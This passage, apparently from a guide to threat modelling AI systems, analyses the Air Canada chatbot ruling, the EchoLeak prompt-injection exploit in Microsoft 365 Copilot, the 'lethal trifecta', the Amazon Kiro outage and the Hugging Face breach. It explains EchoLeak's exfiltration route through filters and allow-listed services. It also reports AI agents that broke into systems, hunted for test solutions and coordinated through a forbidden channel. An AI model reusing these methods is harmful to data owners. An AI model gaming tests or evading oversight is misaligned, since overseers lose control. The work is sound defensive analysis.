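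Moffatt also phoned the airline and, by Moffatt's account, a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence of whether the representative mentioned claims after travel. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the outward flight and, five days later, $845.38 for the return, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. The two sides were still exchanging emails on 5 February 2023, when Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

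Air Canada argued before the tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. It also relied on terms in its tariff, and denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers rejected these arguments. The airline had not produced the relevant part of the tariff or explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt reasonable care over the accuracy of what it published and failed to take it, and Moffatt suffered a loss by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer.

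He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages calculation contains two addition errors. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, but the calculation uses $1,630.36, and the parts of the reduced outward fare add up to $464.23, not $474.23. With both corrected, the damages would have been $670.88. The errors don't affect a threat model, but they show that even a primary source needs checking.

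### A gap that the tribunal could leave open

Rivers wrote that Air Canada "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot". He instead defined a chatbot in general terms, as an automated system that gives information in response to a person's input, and noted that both sides implicitly agreed that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. The decision therefore establishes that software displayed the answer, but not how that software worked.

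Rivers did not need to know more about the chatbot, because he reasoned that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a chatbot or a fixed page. A tribunal can also fill some gaps in the evidence by rule, whereas an engineer has no comparable rule for a missing system diagram. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

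The date is the only other clue to the technology. Moffatt used the chatbot nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies could already rent language models then, so Air Canada's chatbot could have used one, but many customer-service chatbots of the period displayed answers that staff had written in advance.

### How the retellings filled the gap

By the time of the decision, in February 2024, readers had had more than a year of ChatGPT, and "chatbot" suggested a language model. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), which a panel of experts wrote for security teams, opens its set of example incidents with this case. Several of its details go beyond the tribunal's record:

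- "Hallucination", the usual word for a false statement that a language model generates. **Unsupported.** Nobody gave the tribunal evidence of a language model.
- A policy "that did not exist". **Only partly supported.** The answer contradicted the airline's page, but an earlier version of the policy might have allowed such claims. The airline supplied a screenshot of the page, and Rivers gives no date for it.
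- Denial of a "rightful refund". **Unsupported.** Under the policy on the page no refund was due, and Rivers awarded damages for a misleading statement instead.
- The label "Excessive Agency", OWASP's category for systems with more power to act than they should have. **Unsupported.** The chatbot displayed text, and it was the airline's staff who refused the refund.
- Damage to public trust. **Outside the record.** Rivers made no finding about the airline's reputation.

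The guide is right about the financial harm, the order to pay and the absence of a cyberattack. A second OWASP page, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, uses the case as an example of a model producing factual errors. It refers to "travelers" and "operational disruptions", but the decision concerns one traveller and mentions no disruption to the airline's operations.

Earlier press coverage had made the same assumption. Ars Technica's 2024 headline was *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*, and a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database says the chatbot "hallucinated an answer". The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses the case among disputes over generative AI.

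McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, also from a law firm, changes the airline's defence too, reporting that Air Canada argued its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In the decision, Rivers uses those words to describe what the airline's argument amounted to, and he introduces them with "In effect". The airline's recorded argument was about its liability for agents and representatives in general.

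Case libraries can misstate what the tribunal found. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), the tribunal confirmed a direct link between the "AI system's malfunction" and the loss. In fact, the tribunal found that the airline had been careless, but it made no finding of a malfunction. The chatbot could have given the wrong advice while working as designed, for example if an employee had typed the wrong rule into a script.

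The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* is more careful. The current title includes the word "Reportedly", which was absent from an earlier version still on the database's test site, "Customer Overcharged Due to Air Canada Chatbot's False Discount Claims". But the hedging is inconsistent. The summary uses "reportedly" for the tribunal's payment order, which anyone can confirm in the decision, while an automatic label gives the cause of the risk as "AI" without qualification. The list of alleged developers and deployers includes the chatbot itself alongside Air Canada. The record is based on six news articles, one of them about insurance, and does not include the decision as a source.

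### Three systems that fit the facts

The nine-step procedure produced one diagram for Replit and then several possible causes, but in the Air Canada case each possible cause needs its own diagram. All of these diagrams contain the passenger, the chatbot, the bereavement page, the refund form and the staff who handle claims, but they differ in where the text of the chatbot's answer came from.

If the chatbot used scripted answers, staff at the airline or a supplier wrote an answer for each common topic, and the software matched the passenger's words or menu choice to a topic and displayed the saved text. The false sentence would have been in the script before Moffatt asked, because somebody had misunderstood the policy or had changed the page and forgotten to update the script. The threat in this design is wrong content that nobody is responsible for keeping correct, and every passenger who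 reaches that topic receives it. The airline could address this by giving each answer an owner and a review date, and by reviewing every answer that mentions a policy when that policy changes. A tool for detecting hallucinations would not help, since the software generates nothing.

**Retrieval from an outdated page.** This design works like the invented shop's chatbot, with a stored copy of the airline's web pages as the document collection. Suppose the airline had once accepted claims after travel and the copy still contained the old page. The chatbot would then accurately reproduce an outdated policy. The threat lies in the data flow from the website to the copy. To address it, the airline would have to delete withdrawn pages from the copy and refresh it whenever a policy changed. Comparing the answer with the retrieved passage, a common safeguard for such systems, would not reveal the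 error because the two agree.

**Free generation.** A language model composes the answer from its training and standing instructions, without being given the policy text. It could combine real details, such as the reduced fares and the refund form, with a 90-day rule it generated because such rules are common. Reviewing the stored content would not reveal the error, because the sentence was never stored. The threat is that the model can state terms on the company's behalf without a source. The airline could restrict answers about fares to approved text, or have the chatbot pass such questions to an employee. Testers would have to ask the same question many times in different words, because the error might appear in only some answers.

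A product could mix these designs, for example by using a language model to choose among scripted answers. The details in the decision fit a stored answer somewhat better than a generated one. The chatbot's answer is in formal prose with a working link and the name of a form, and the airline's representative wrote of updating the chatbot as if that were a routine edit. None of this is strong evidence, because a language model can also write formal prose with links, and companies update language models too.

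The airline's logs and dated copies of its bereavement page could narrow the choice. If the logs contained identical sentences in replies to other passengers, free generation would be unlikely. The retrieval explanation, at least in this form, requires that the airline once accepted claims made after travel, and the dated copies could show whether it did.

### What holds whichever system it was

An engineer who took OWASP's account at face value would guard against hallucination and leave the first two designs exposed. But part of the threat model doesn't depend on the choice. Without product names, it reads:

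- A company states the same rule in two public places, and the two versions conflict. A customer spends money on the strength of the more generous version, and the company's staff then apply the stricter one.

The decision supports every part of that entry. It is unknown whether the airline had no check between the two channels or had one that failed, but the conflicting answer reached a customer. The failure involved no adversary and still caused a real loss.

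The link in the chatbot's answer led to the correct rule, and Air Canada relied on it in its defence, but it was not an effective control because it left the customer to find the contradiction. The telephone call was another chance to catch the error, so a reviewer should add the telephone line to the diagram as a third channel for the same policy, even though what the representative told Moffatt about late claims is unknown.

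The airline could also have detected the conflict without knowing how the chatbot worked. A tester could ask every channel whether a passenger can claim the reduced fare after travelling, compare the replies with the official policy, and repeat the test whenever the policy or the software changes. This would expose the problem in all three designs, although the tester would have to ask the question repeatedly if the answers were generated. To fix the problem, however, an engineer would need to know which design the chatbot used, and therefore whether to correct a script, refresh a copy or restrict a model.

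The threat model could include one more entry, under repudiation in STRIDE, because the proof of what the chatbot had displayed came from the customer, in Moffatt's screenshot. A passenger without a screenshot would have had a much weaker claim. Keeping a transcript of each conversation and the version of the chatbot that produced it would protect both sides. It would also have settled much of the uncertainty about the chatbot's design.

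### Recording a cause that nobody has established

Case libraries constantly face this problem. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposed a way to record technical causes from public reports and how certain each one is. Its Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy has three linked sets of labels, which cover the system's purpose, the technology it used, and the technical failures that contributed to the harm.

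An annotator begins with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The annotator then retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal and uses the technologies they involved, along with expert knowledge, to choose likely technologies for the new case. Incidents that share those technologies then help the annotator identify likely failures. The annotator must support each label with passages from the reports and a written rationale, and mark it "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known label as one that almost certainly applies and a potential label as one that probably does.

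The database has not applied GMF to the Air Canada case. An annotator who worked from the decision, using labels that already exist in the taxonomy, might produce this:

| Field | Candidate label | Marking | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chatbot | Known | Moffatt used the airline's support chatbot, and both sides accepted that no employee was answering |
| Technology | Conditional Logic (fixed if-then rules) | Potential, but only if the annotator thinks it more likely than not | The date, the finished wording and the talk of an update fit a scripted answer; none of them excludes a language model |
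| Technology | Transformer (the design behind most language models) | Left out | The support comes from later retellings |
| Technical failure | Misinformation Generation Hazard | Left out | It would apply if a model had composed the answer, which nobody has established |

The empty places show a limit of the two markings. The three designs are competing explanations, so at most one can be more likely than not, as the website's definition of "potential" requires. An annotator who thinks they are about equally likely can't mark any of them "potential" and has to put them in the comments, where a search by label will miss them.

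Using earlier incidents also carries a risk. If most chatbots in the database are labelled Transformer, the method will push the annotator towards that label for this one too. Some of the earlier labels may themselves be guesses, and a new guess based on them adds no evidence. In the first batch of 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor report, 51 per cent of the labels were potential. The written rationale protects against this, because a later reader can see that a label rests on resemblance and remove it.

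By 2024, annotators had applied GMF to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the AI Incident Database, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports that such labels are still optional and that most records contain only the basic fields.

*Lessons for Editors* accepts that some uncertainty will remain however good the labels are. It distinguishes facts that are not public from facts that nobody can recover. The design of Air Canada's chatbot is not public, but the airline or its supplier could presumably still describe it. The exact wording that other passengers saw in November 2022 may be impossible to recover if nobody kept the logs. The paper therefore expects gaps even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

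The editors list causation among the facts that may be unattainable. Rivers faced a version of their test, which asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. He accepted, on the balance of probabilities, that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. This finding establishes how the chatbot's answer led to the loss, but not what caused the chatbot to give that answer, which GMF tries to record.

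The extent of the harm is also uncertain because it depends on the chatbot's architecture, which is unknown. A scripted error would have reached everyone who asked about the topic while the script was in place, whereas a generated one might have reached only Moffatt. The database dates the incident to 11 November 2022, the day of the conversation, but the wrong answer may have been on the site for months before that, and the airline was still planning an update in February. For repeated failures of one system, the editors suggest adding "variants" to the original record, which are further cases with the same causes, similar harms and the same system. If another passenger produced an identical screenshot, an editor could add it to Incident 639 as a variant, and it would also be the first public evidence that the answer came from a stored text.

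## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: a known system and no known victim

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers employees' questions from the emails, files and chats that they have permission to read. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, published an attack it called EchoLeak, which let an outsider extract that material by sending one email. The researchers described the attack's path through the system part by part, but nobody has identified a person or company that lost anything. This is the opposite of the Air Canada case, where the loss is certain but the software is unknown.

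### From discovery to repair

The main source is Aim's technical report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Aim sells software that protects AI systems and recommends it at the end of the report. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss gave more of the history in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). According to Gruss, the team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot works, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, then found related problems in May.

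*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study from George Washington University, dates the final repair to May. Microsoft and Aim both disclosed the flaw on 11 June. The copy of Ravia's report on the website of Cato Networks, where he now works, is dated 31 May, but Goldman's article of 11 June describes the flaw as revealed that day. The flaw's number in the public list of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, was reserved on 9 April (GCVE, 2025), which fits Gruss's account of a first repair that month.

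Microsoft's advisory describes the flaw in one sentence. The copy in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) adds that Microsoft had fully mitigated the problem, users needed to do nothing, and nobody had exploited it. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report allowed the company to act "before our customers were impacted". Ravia also knew of no affected customers, but he cites Microsoft's assurance, so all these statements rest on Microsoft's word.

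Microsoft was well placed to check for victims, because the last step of the attack ran through one of its own services, which may have kept logs. The spokesperson did not say in the statement what the company examined. A victim would have had little chance of noticing the attack, since the email could include an instruction to Copilot not to cite it as a source, and Reddy and Gujral compare the visible effect to a broken image. A threat model should therefore record "no known victim" rather than "no victim".

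### The path through Copilot

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the organisation's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and gives them to a language model with the question. The invented shop's chatbot works the same way, and EchoLeak resembles the case of the supplier's product sheet with a hidden instruction. But the attacker never sees Copilot's answer, so the data has to get out by a different route.

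| What happens | Trust boundary crossed | Control in place | Control that would have acted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside email arrives in an employee's mailbox | Between the internet and the organisation's mail store | Ordinary mail filters, which had no malware to find | Keeping outside mail out of the material that Copilot searches |
| The employee asks a question, and retrieval places the email beside private data in the model's input | Between text by outsiders and text by staff | A classifier for prompt injection, which let the email through | Using internal sources only, unless the employee asks for outside mail |
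| The model follows the email's text as an instruction | Between data and commands | None described beyond the classifier | Marking outside text as material that carries no authority |
| The answer includes an image whose web address contains private data | Between the model and the program that displays its answer | A filter for outside links, which missed one way of writing them | Removing every link and image that points outside an approved list |
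| The browser requests the image, and the data reaches the attacker's server | Between the organisation and the internet | A list of approved sites, which included a Teams service that fetched other addresses on request | Taking that service off the list, or limiting what it may fetch |

Ravia's report supports most of the first and third columns. The boundaries are inferred from his account, and the remedies come mostly from Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack. They also provide a grid showing which defence should stop which step. They call the grid theoretical in its caption and state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, yet they refer to "our tests" in the accompanying text. They also mark the restriction to internal sources as failing against the complete leak, although they predict in the text that it would stop EchoLeak. The remedies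 are reasonable proposals, but nobody has shown that they work in this case.

They also differ in strength. Marking outside text still depends on the model following the marking, much as Replit's code freeze depended on the model following a sentence in a file. Ordinary software can enforce the other four, but they make Copilot less useful, because employees often want it to read mail from customers and suppliers.

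Goldman reports that Copilot scans mail "in the background", which suggests that delivery alone would set off the leak. Ravia and Kumar et al. instead describe retrieval in response to a user's question. On their account, "zero-click" means that the victim need not open the email or click a link, but somebody still has to use Copilot. The researchers made retrieval more likely by covering many common office topics in one long email. A threat model should show the employee's question as a trigger, because a company isn't exposed to this attack path if its staff never ask Copilot anything.

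Some parts of a diagram of this attack would have to be marked as uncertain. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search ranks passages, so his explanation of the method rests on an assumption about the ranking. In its one-sentence description, Microsoft doesn't identify the part it changed. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming outside mail. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes settings that keep outside or sensitive mail away from Copilot, while Ravia believed no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Both can be right if the settings came later or did not cover the whole attack path.

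### From one disclosure to a pattern

Without product names, the threat reads:

- A system can read private data, takes in text from outsiders, and can cause a request to an outside server. An outsider's text leads it to put private data into that request.

The best-known name for this combination is the "lethal trifecta", from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The essay appeared five days after the EchoLeak disclosure, but Willison had already used the phrase on 26 May about a flaw in GitHub's official connector for AI agents.

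The essay cites two other recent cases besides EchoLeak, both described in Willison's running collection, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. In the GitHub case, an attacker posts a comment on a public software project. The owner's agent reads the comment, looks through the owner's private projects, and publishes their names in a proposed change to the public project. In the GitLab case, an instruction hidden in a public project's code leads GitLab's assistant, Duo, to fetch a private code change and place it in an image address. The essay also lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, including products from Google, Amazon and Slack. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

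Cases published since then also fit the pattern. Gruss told Goldman that he worried about Salesforce's Agentforce, another platform for AI agents. In September 2025 the security company Noma Security demonstrated a leak in Agentforce. The hostile text came in through a web form for prospective customers, and the data left through an image on a website that Salesforce had approved. That website's domain had expired, so the researchers bought it. In May 2026 Willison recorded a leak in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. Its agent could email the user without approval, and images in those emails could send data out when the user opened them. An engineer who had copied only the fix to Copilot's chat window would have missed this route.

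Ravia proposed a different generalisation, the "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text causes a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that narrower categories produce better defences, just as identifying stack overflow as a specific kind of memory error led to a protection designed for it. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, replied that the pattern was not new and did not need a term, since language models have never been able to take the source of text into account. Ravia's category may help someone building a detector, but the three conditions are more useful for a threat model because an analyst can look for them on a diagram before anyone has written an attack.

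### A system with one condition missing

Supabase, a database service, offers a connector that lets an AI agent work on a customer's database. In a scenario from the security firm General Analysis, which Willison recounts, a developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains a hostile instruction, and the agent follows it by reading a private table of access tokens and copying them into the ticket, where the attacker can read them. All three conditions hold, and the data gets out through the agent's write access to the database.

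Supabase's documentation recommends a read-only setting, which still lets the agent read the hostile ticket and the private tokens but stops it from writing the tokens anywhere the attacker can see. The pattern predicts that this leak will fail, as it does on the diagram. But this prediction covers only the connector. If the developer's editor also has a tool that opens web pages, the third condition is met again, and the agent can send the tokens out in a web address. The analyst therefore has to check the conditions for everything the agent can reach. Willison still considers the read-only setting risky.

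A condition that seems to be missing may also turn out to be present. Anthropic designed the web-reading tool in its Claude assistant to refuse any address that the model had composed, which blocked the usual way of sending data out. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way round this rule. The tool could follow links on pages that it had already opened, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter and had Claude spell out the user's details by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. The attack still fits the pattern, because it relied on a way to send data out, but a diagram that showed no such route would have been wrong.

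The three conditions don't show how often an attack would succeed, even when all are present. Willison advises removing one of them because he distrusts products that claim to detect most attacks. However, in August 2026 he reported an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code's automatic mode. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and an attacker can keep inventing new ones. Willison wanted independent confirmation. Until there is some, an analyst has good reason to lower the estimated likelihood for that product, but little reason to remove the threat from the threat model.

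### Failures outside the pattern

The three conditions describe data theft through hostile text. They would not have helped anyone foresee the Replit deletion, which involved no outsider and no leak, or the Air Canada answer, which disclosed nothing private. Willison treats accidental damage by agents as a separate problem from prompt injection.

Some prompt injections fall outside as well, because they need neither private data nor an outside request. An injection that makes the shop's chatbot issue a refund is one example. Injected text can also falsify an answer. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits outgoing requests to prevent leaks, but OpenAI warns in its description of the mode that an injection in a web page or uploaded file could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

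A third gap is accidental leaks, such as the shop chatbot's disclosure of a staff note, because nobody has planted an instruction and the data goes straight to the person who asked. An analyst who checks only for the three conditions would pass that design, so the check can only supplement STRIDE and the question about misused permissions.

### What to call it

Reddy and Gujral's full title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Kumar and colleagues code it as "demonstrated" because no source documents harm to a customer, and they note the conflict with the title. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the product was real and in use, which is one sense of "real-world", and Reddy and Gujral also write that disclosure and repair prevented harm. Ezell and colleagues likewise describe an exploit by red-teamers, who attack systems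 to test them. EchoLeak would be an "issue" under the AI Incident Database's definitions and a "hazard" under the OECD's.

Reddy and Gujral's claim that such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak is harder to defend, given Willison's fourteen earlier cases. Those cases also count against the conclusion of Ravia's report, which calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that adversaries could weaponise. In the questions and answers after the conclusion, Ravia claims only that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on a widely used generative AI product to require no specific user behaviour and to leave what could leak unrestricted.

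The choice of label matters when a team ranks threats. Suppose a company building its own email assistant has time to address either a leak like EchoLeak or a conflict between two statements of its refund policy. The leak probably deserves to come first, because the company's own diagram contains all three conditions and its mailboxes hold a great deal of private data. If the team ranked by realised harm, it would put the refund policy first, because a tribunal documented a loss of several hundred dollars. Reading "real-world exploit" as evidence of attacks on customers would lead the team to put the leak first, but for a worse reason, since nobody has documented such attacks.

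Security teams often rank flaws with CVSS, a standard formula that gives each one a severity from 0 to 10. GCVE's record shows that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both judged the attack easy and the loss of confidentiality high, but only Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could also alter some data. The first difference is a disagreement about a trust boundary, which readers can't see from the scores alone.

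Microsoft also marked the exploit "unproven", although Ravia describes a working one. In STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), the severity score of another Copilot flaw with identical ratings falls from 9.3 to 8.1 once the CVSS formula accounts for the unproven exploit and the official fix. With exploit maturity at its highest setting, the score would be 8.9. The exploit rating therefore changes the score by at most 0.8 points, but a team that considers only realised harm would discard the case, along with nearly all the other researcher disclosures in Kumar and colleagues' registry.

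Neither ranking properly reflects the repair. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install. Yet vuln.today's automated page, *CVE-2025-32711* (2026), lists no patch and recommends applying Microsoft's updates immediately. GCVE's record, updated long after the repair, includes a forecast of about a 7 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for about 94 per cent of listed flaws. A team can avoid these mistakes by recording separately whether harm was documented, whether the attack path was shown to exist, whether the flaw is still open, and whether its own system has the same conditions.

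### Why researchers' reports cannot show frequency

Detailed researcher disclosures are among the best public sources for drawing an architecture diagram. The official descriptions of EchoLeak and of the flaw that STAR Labs lists are almost identical, since both mention command injection and the disclosure of information over a network. An engineer could not tell from them whether the two flaws involve the same component. Ravia's report identifies the entry point, the safeguards and the exit, because Aim's researchers had to get past each safeguard in turn.

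But researchers choose which products to examine. Aim spent three months on one of the most widely used assistants, and a less popular product with the same weakness might never get that attention. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day on flaws in different AI tools, so a monthly count of disclosures would show a surge that reflects his publishing schedule. Kumar and colleagues find that one research site supplies the largest share of records in their registry, and that sources seldom report controls that worked.

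Companies also influence how many cases become public. When a researcher reported that Google's programming tool Antigravity could leak data through images, Google replied that this was intended behaviour. Google also lists such leaks among the tool's known issues, for which it pays no reward, so outsiders have less reason to look for more.

Even for the system he studied, Ravia gives no success rate. He reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but not how many questions the team tried or how often the whole chain worked. An engineer can copy his attack path onto a diagram with some confidence, but has to estimate its likelihood another way, such as by repeatedly testing their own system.

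## Accounts that conflict or change: the Amazon Kiro outage and the Hugging Face breach

Engineers can rely mainly on one detailed technical report for EchoLeak. Two accounts of an Amazon outage in December 2025 disagree about its cause. There are several accounts of a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the apparent attacker and motive both changed within six weeks. Engineers can't wait for every dispute to end before they write a threat model, so they need to know which details they can use now and which they may have to revise.

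### What Amazon conceded and what it denied

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to software developers and its own engineers also use. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, linked Kiro to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* retells the newspaper's claims in detail. Amazon responded in a blog post on 20 February. GeekWire compared the two accounts and added a later clarification from an Amazon spokesperson.

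| Point | Unnamed employees, in the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system that customers use, for 13 hours in mid-December | Confirms an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China; calls it brief but gives no duration |
| What Kiro did | Engineers let it make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Confirms the involvement of AI tools, as "a coincidence"; neither confirms nor denies the deletion |
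| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | Denies that AI was the cause; blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer running them | Confirms that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, though AWS normally requires it | States that Kiro asks for authorisation by default; made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards |
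| A second outage | Another in recent months, involving the company's Amazon Q Developer tool | Denies that it affected AWS |

Amazon called the claim about a second AWS outage "entirely false", but it was disputing which part of the company had the outage, not whether one happened. The company had already told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and the spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in Amazon.

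Neither account covers what the engineer had asked Kiro to do, or why the service took so long to restore. It is also unknown whether Kiro asked for authorisation and the engineer agreed, or somebody had turned off the authorisation requests. According to The Decoder, Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem, which would probably answer some of these questions.

### One permission design, described twice

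The two explanations of the cause are compatible. An engineer had a role with more permissions than intended, and Kiro worked with those permissions. The employees pointed to the action Kiro took, while Amazon pointed to the permissions that allowed it. A narrower role would have blocked the change, but the broad role did no damage until a person or tool used it.

Amazon argues that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is a good reason to fix the role, but it doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have deleted the environment, and the AI Incident Database's test of causation depends on that. Amazon also told reporters that it had no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Checking this would require error rates for changes made with and without AI tools, which the company's published reply doesn't include.

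The approval controls also differ more than Amazon's statement suggests. By default, Kiro requests approval from the engineer running it, who can approve in a hurry without reading the request. Users can also configure which actions Kiro may take. Peer review requires approval from someone else, who may notice that the change affects a live service.

Without product names, the two accounts support this threat:

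- A coding agent works with the permissions of the engineer who runs it. Those permissions are broader than intended, and the engineer can change a live service without a second person's approval. A damaging change goes through, and the service stops.

Amazon confirms the excess permissions and the interruption. Employees reported the lack of a second approval, and the new peer-review rule supports their account. Only the employees reported the deletion and the 13-hour duration, so an analyst should mark both as "stated" and leave them out of the general threat. The remedies are a separate, narrower role for the agent and a second approval that software enforces. If a company only banned agents from its live systems, the broad role would remain, and a tired engineer could use it to do the same damage.

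The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) presents both accounts and hedges them. However, as in the Air Canada record, the automatic label gives "AI" as the cause, and the list of implicated AI systems includes Cost Explorer, the service that failed. One of the five reports is Amazon's post. Three others, from The Verge, Engadget and Gizmodo, retell the Financial Times article, so they don't independently confirm the deletion.

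### Who gains from each account

Amazon has an obvious interest in blaming the outage on "user error". GeekWire notes that it sells agentic tools to AWS customers and that AWS, its most profitable division, earned $12.5 billion in operating income in the previous quarter. Admitting that it misconfigured its own access controls is also embarrassing for a cloud provider, though less so than blaming a product it sells. The admission therefore deserves more confidence than Amazon's denial that the product was at fault.

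The employees' interests are harder to judge because they are anonymous. They may have wanted to protect colleagues from blame, or to slow the company's adoption of agents. The account of the December outage is somewhat more credible because four people gave it to the newspaper, but they may all have been repeating the same internal post-mortem.

A similar dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributed a crash to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Fortune reported that CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal documents citing "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference was deleted before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools,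 and that its systems had allowed a user error to have too wide an effect. It also complained that other outlets were repeating claims the Financial Times had since corrected.

The deleted reference could have been a drafting mistake or an awkward finding that somebody wanted removed. An analyst can't tell which from the final document, and a reader with only that document wouldn't know that anything had been deleted.

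### The Hugging Face breach at three dates

The public record of the Hugging Face breach changed more, because the first account came from the victim and the later ones from the company whose systems had carried out the attack. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, a connection it had made internally the day before. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It produced the report with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

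| Public after | Apparent actor | Systems affected | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | An unnamed attacker using an autonomous agent system; model unknown | Part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, some internal datasets, several credentials | None given |
| 20–21 July: OpenAI identifies its agents, then announces it | OpenAI's models in an internal security test: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Hugging Face's production infrastructure and OpenAI's research environment | To get the test's solutions and cheat |
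| 26 August: reports by OpenAI and by METR with Redwood | Mainly the unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for about 5 per cent; about 700 agents took part | The same, in more detail, plus accounts on other companies' services and further OpenAI systems up to 19 July | METR and Redwood: mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI: looking up solutions was "a primary driver", and the scorer was a reason to continue |

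In its first account, Hugging Face said it did not know which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI had been running its own models with reduced safeguards for a test. A list of possible explanations can therefore leave out the true one, even after an examination of more than 17,000 recorded events.

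Others had begun to draw lessons from the breach before OpenAI's announcement. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released *Hugging Face's Autonomous AI Agent Breach* (2026) on 19 July, with guidance for what it called "Agentic-Attacker Incidents". On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still relied on Hugging Face's account. The Alliance's second paper, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), came out on 27 July and named an OpenAI model as the attacker. A reader who found the first paper without its date could easily miss that the attacker had since been identified.

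### What the new actor changed

The revised account of who was responsible made little difference to the defences Hugging Face itself needed. Harmful material from outside had reached its production systems. Either way, it had to close that route and replace the exposed credentials, so its threat model could keep the entries for both.

The announcement added a new kind of threat for companies that test agents. On 16 July such a company would have seen itself as a possible victim, but by 21 July it also had to consider that its own test could attack somebody else without anyone directing it. The breach is an attack on Hugging Face's threat-model diagram and a failure with no adversary on OpenAI's, so a library with a single field for "attack or accident" would record only one of the two.

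The agents' motive affects which remedy to choose, but the main evidence for it is their reasoning traces, which are not always reliable. In the test, ExploitGym, agents had to break into a practice program in a prescribed way and retrieve data as proof. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through a shared channel they were not supposed to have.

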